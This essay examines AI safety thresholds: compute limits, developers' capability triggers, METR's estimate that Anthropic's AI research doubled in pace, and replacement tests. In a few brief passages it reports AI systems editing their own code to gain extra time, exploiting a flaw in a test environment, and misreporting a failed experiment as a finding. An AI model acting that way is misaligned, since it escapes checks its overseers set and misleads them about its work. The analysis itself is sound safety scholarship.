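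In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improved about sixfold a year. At that rate, abilities that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 3 × 10²³ two years later (10²⁵ ÷ 6²). A model with those abilities would then fall far below the EU's unchanged threshold.

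A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so Kaplan's figure does not show that the Claude models fall outside the EU's presumption. The figure is more relevant to California's SB 53, a 2025 law that defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan counts training compute the way the law does, most of Anthropic's 2026 models do not meet that definition. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so regulators may have to rely on developers for correct figures.

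The EU's standard also shifts, because it compares models with "the most advanced" ones and each new leading model raises the bar. A model that qualified in 2024 might not qualify on its capabilities in 2026. This makes sense if the aim is to watch for new and unfamiliar risks, but less so for a danger such as help with making a pathogen, which does not shrink when newer models are more capable. The Commission can change the compute threshold as technology develops, but it would need regular measurements of capability to know when to change it.

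### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told United States federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The standard definition of AI in federal law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, which includes spam filters. An agency that announces a programme for "Super Intelligence" may therefore be buying ordinary software. Anyone who uses government documents to trace how capable officials thought AI was will find a sudden jump in the autumn of 2026, caused by the order rather than by any new system.

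## Safety thresholds and when they are declared met

Most of the safety thresholds that AI developers set for themselves describe what a model can do, unlike the legal limits based on the number of training operations, so someone at the company has to judge whether a model meets them. If a threshold amounts to "as good as one of our staff", the judges may keep finding faults that no human colleague would have and conclude that the model falls short, so the safeguards could come late.

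### Three kinds of trigger

Some thresholds concern replacing a human worker, others helping a person do something dangerous, and others speeding up AI research. The table gives examples from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes parts of the Anthropic policy. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its rules, so the OpenAI wording may be out of date.

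| Developer | Replacing workers | Helping someone do harm | Speeding up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Producing novel chemical or biological weapons | "as much progress in one year as one would see in two" at the baseline pace |
| OpenAI | A superhuman research scientist | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
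| Google DeepMind | A model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" | Help that lets people with modest resources cause severe harm | Progress substantially faster than historical rates |

Only the replacement thresholds depend directly on a comparison with human workers. They require human-level work but not human-like methods. To take over a job, though, a model needs every ability the job requires, so the last ability to develop determines when the threshold is met, as in the forecasts of "every task". A model that forgets everything between projects might fail as a replacement even if its research is excellent.

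To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous help, the developer compares what a person can do with and without the model. A model can cross such a threshold even if it would be very bad at most jobs. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model gave such help, and it did not have to decide whether the model was generally intelligent.

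OpenAI also has a lower research threshold, which a model meets if it helps as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. The human worker is used only to measure how useful the model is.

### From one junior researcher to the whole research staff

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research several times. In October 2024, a model could cross it by either fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with better ways of using it. Anthropic estimated that effective scaling had averaged about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so fitting two years of progress into one would mean roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year (35 × 35). In March 2025, Anthropic split the two criteria into separate thresholds,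 each with its own safeguards.

Under an early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. But the company itself judged whether its models had passed. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2024 version, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter objected that the chief executive had a strong incentive to decide in favour of deployment. Another replied that the chief executive only approved or rejected a report arguing that the model was below the threshold. This role gives the chief executive less discretion but doesn't remove the incentive.

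The tests could also underrate a model. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered, though it thought the risk that it had substantially underrated its models was low. The lack of such techniques is an auxiliary factor of the kind Millière and Rathkopf describe. It matters more in a safety test than in an argument about intelligence, because a low score can lead to weaker safeguards.

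By early 2026 the automated tests were of little use because Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

METR (2026), the independent evaluator behind the time-horizon measure, considered the survey weak evidence. The sample was small, the wording could have influenced the answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 randomly chosen staff had all answered "no", about 17% of all staff could still disagree, since the chance of that result would then be about 5% (0.83¹⁶). METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

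METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself. Employees asked whether a model could replace a junior colleague might truthfully say no even if it helped them get far more done. This is the clearest example of a comparison with human workers drawing attention away from a risk.

A critic quoted in *wunan's shortform* noted that employees who used one Claude model heavily reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of over three, and that Anthropic had given little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration. Another commenter did not believe the figures, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Newer models may help much more, but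 the experiment is a good reason not to set a safety threshold by how productive people feel.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Because it was unsure how its models compared with humans, it had already promised to publish a report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

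Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. By July the replacement test covered all of the company's research scientists and engineers instead of a single junior one. The timing looks bad, since Anthropic stopped using the easier test just as it was becoming hard to say that models failed it. No human could pass the new test, because nobody can do the work of a whole research staff. However, the acceleration test had been in the policy since 2024, and it is closer to the danger that AI development might become too fast for people to oversee.

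### What a doubling means

Readers of Anthropic's February policy could take "doubling" to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic said it meant the rate of improvement, and described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

The two readings are far apart. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the difference with a simple model in which the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

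√(research labour × computing power for experiments).

If AI doubles the labour and computing power stays the same, algorithmic progress becomes only √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Doubling its speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Better models also come from using more computing power for training. So for overall capabilities to improve twice as fast through better algorithms alone, Cotra thinks algorithmic progress must be two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour.

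Her model is crude, and real research may depend on experiments more than she assumed, or less. But it shows that the employees' reported doubling of productivity, taken at face value, would already have met the threshold under one reading and fallen well short of it under the other.

The baseline also changed. In its 2024 wording, Anthropic compared progress with the average from 2018 to 2024. Under the July 2026 policy, according to Zinner, Anthropic compares it with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Comparing with the fastest period makes the threshold harder to meet, but it also makes an ordinary good year less likely to trigger it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes since the previous report.

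The case for letting developers revise thresholds is that they wrote the early ones before anyone knew how to test for them. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" in practice than it had expected. Keeping a badly specified threshold would be a mistake, because staff would spend time arguing about the meaning of terms like "entry-level". A developer can make revisions more credible by applying both the old and new wording to the same model and publishing the results, so outsiders can see whether the change altered the verdict.

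### Anthropic's statement of 10 November 2026

In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of one paragraph in its filings. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. It gave as its grounds "what we expect from future models" and how fast it was progressing overall, not anything its current models had been seen to do.

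A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's research staff. The two documents are consistent because the policy lets the company declare the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling.

Acting on expectations makes sense for a safety rule. Benchmark results reflect research from several months earlier, so a company that waits for them will add its safeguards after the acceleration has begun. But outsiders cannot check an expectation, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

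When the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves", and doing more security research and alignment testing. It does not require a pause. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The setting of the announcement gave Anthropic mixed motives. A company selling shares might want investors to know how fast it is progressing, but it can be sued for leaving out a known risk. Neither motive means the statement was wrong.

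### METR's estimate and the August report

The outside evidence came five days earlier, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

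The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

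METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If progress doubled and AI caused the same share of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. The doubling would still satisfy Anthropic's policy, which requires only that AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of it.

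METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment more than usual. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It omitted the limitation to well-specified tasks, which matters because nobody knows how far the result applies to work without clear goals.

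METR (2026), in a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes from the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

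METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was literally correct, but its estimate was far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so readers of the public version would have thought the company was further from its threshold than it was. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

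Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, went further than her colleagues and wrote on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. Forecasters had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also argues that the acceleration is hard to see without data on unreleased models. If so, outsiders could not have detected it by testing public models.

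### DeepMind's October report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

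The 88% figure is weak evidence about acceleration, because a programmer who steers ten changes a day instead of one is working much faster even though every change still needs a human. The steady index is better evidence, since it measures the rate of progress directly. Perhaps Anthropic was accelerating and DeepMind was not. The companies also used different indices, and no outside evaluator seems to have studied DeepMind's data as METR studied Anthropic's. A few weeks later, in an interview reported by The News International, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the October report unless the situation changed quickly or he was describing something the index does not measure.

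### Failing every job and still doubling the pace

In the same month that Anthropic declared its threshold met, six AI models failed a replacement test at the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave the models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task.

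The best models in an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. An October article, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), explains that this is still a failure because Epoch would hand over a task only if the work met every requirement on the graders' list. The unmet requirements were often the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, an error that would require an employee to redo the experiment.

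No model passed any task, but this result is less striking because Epoch removes tasks that models can do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing the task is sensible if the aim is to study what AI still can't do. But the test can then never show a model taking over the whole job, because tasks are removed as models master them. A list fixed at the start would show how much of the original work models could now do.

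A model can fail such a test and still speed up research a great deal. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. A model writes a draft that fails the standard, but the employee can check and repair it in four hours. The employee now produces 2.5 times as many reports, although the model has completed none of them on its own. A model could also pass a replacement test without noticeably changing the pace of research, for example if it could fully replace one junior researcher in a staff of hundreds.

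One kind of output can also grow much faster than overall progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Progress could still have only doubled, because code is just one input to research and some of the extra code may be of little value.

Epoch's test suits an employer deciding whether to hand over a task. It would be a poor way to decide when an AI company should strengthen its security, because the company's research could accelerate dangerously while people still checked every result.

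### Whether there will be an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that no event before AGI would make everybody agree that it was close. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. The smoke was reported by 75% of people who were alone, but by only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

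Yudkowsky argued that AI would give no such signal, because even experts often can't tell how close a breakthrough is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. Yudkowsky had also asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them suggested scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. Experts can't tell which success would be the last warning if they can't predict what today's methods will fail to do.

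Katja Grace replied in 2021, in *Beyond fire alarms*, that this argument overstates how well fire alarms work and how much people need them. Alarms often fail to get people out of a building, and people often leave without one because the evidence of a fire builds up or somebody tells them to go. Societies have also acted on dangers that never had a single agreed signal. In her view, the lack of an alarm for AGI need not prevent a response, and people can create their own signals.

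Anthropic's threshold is an attempt to create a signal that everyone would notice. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page, so the announcement fell far short of such a signal. But according to Mowshowitz, the evidence in METR's assessment did lead many people to expect faster progress.

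In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), Scott Alexander argued that people explain away signs of danger in AI. He described a research AI that edited its own code to give itself more time, and a test in which OpenAI's o1 got around a broken hacking exercise by exploiting a flaw in the computer system running it. He argued that years earlier, people would have been plainly alarmed by an AI that rewrote its own code or escaped its test environment, but that this seemed mundane when it happened.

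This is the AI effect applied to danger, and the evidence for it has the same weakness, since most of Alexander's "people" are not named individuals who said beforehand what would alarm them. The calm reaction may also have been correct, because neither program did any harm and o1 was pursuing the goal its testers had set. We should worry if people dismiss each incident separately and nobody asks whether the incidents are becoming more serious. Counting the incidents and grading their severity on a scale written in advance would make any such trend harder to explain away.

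### Documented and inferred delay

Some delay is on record. Anthropic told investors that in the past it had noticed an acceleration only after it occurred, and in August it gave the public a more reassuring description than its private figures supported. If its models did cross the threshold by 15 July, the company declared the threshold met almost four months late. The causes were slow indicators, uncertain estimates and the company's choice of words, not a demand that AI be more like a human.

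The claim that human comparisons delayed safety measures rests on inference. Anthropic's survey asked about replacing a junior researcher, and METR thought the company's argument overlooked acceleration. It is reasonable to suspect that the company would have measured acceleration sooner if it had worried less about replacement. But its policy had always included an acceleration threshold, and the company wrote sabotage reports without waiting for a model to cross either the replacement or the acceleration threshold. No company seems to have published a record of withholding a safeguard because a model was not human-like enough.

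If Anthropic's only trigger had been a model's ability to replace its research staff, the company would not have declared a threshold met in November 2026, because it judged that Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing them. A developer that relies on replacement alone is therefore likely to act later than one that also measures acceleration.

Acting too early also has drawbacks, especially when people are alarmed because a machine seems human. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because its convincing text might help people spread disinformation. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but critics called it a publicity stunt, and false alarms can make people less willing to believe the next warning.

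False alarms are also likely to outnumber real ones as long as dangerous models are rare. Suppose one model in fifty is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test will flag 18 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. A company can accept that ratio if an alarm leads to closer monitoring, but can hardly accept it if each one stops development for a year. Fluent or emotional conversation would be an even worse trigger, because the 1966 chatbot ELIZA would have set it off.

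### A proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people

In late November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

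Perplexity, the measure they suggested, came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

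Developers can calculate perplexity without deciding whether a model thinks like a person or could hold down a job. But for the same reason, perplexity doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were worse than even fairly small language models at guessing the next word or part of a word. By this measure, AI had passed humans before ChatGPT existed, when AI was still plainly worse than people at most work. The limits would therefore have to be based on comparisons with earlier models, and somebody would have to judge separately what each level of perplexity means for human control.

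Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He called the measure an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. He objected to basing a limit on it because it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for things like solving science problems and writing working code. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

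Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game and that a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If the limit applied only to the first stage, a company that had reached it could keep making its models more capable in the second without changing the official figure. The limit might then change how companies build powerful models without slowing the companies down.

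These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, would combine perplexity with other measurements, which could include tests of the finished model. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Perplexity doesn't measure that ability, so the companies would need a separate test of it, applied by someone other than themselves.
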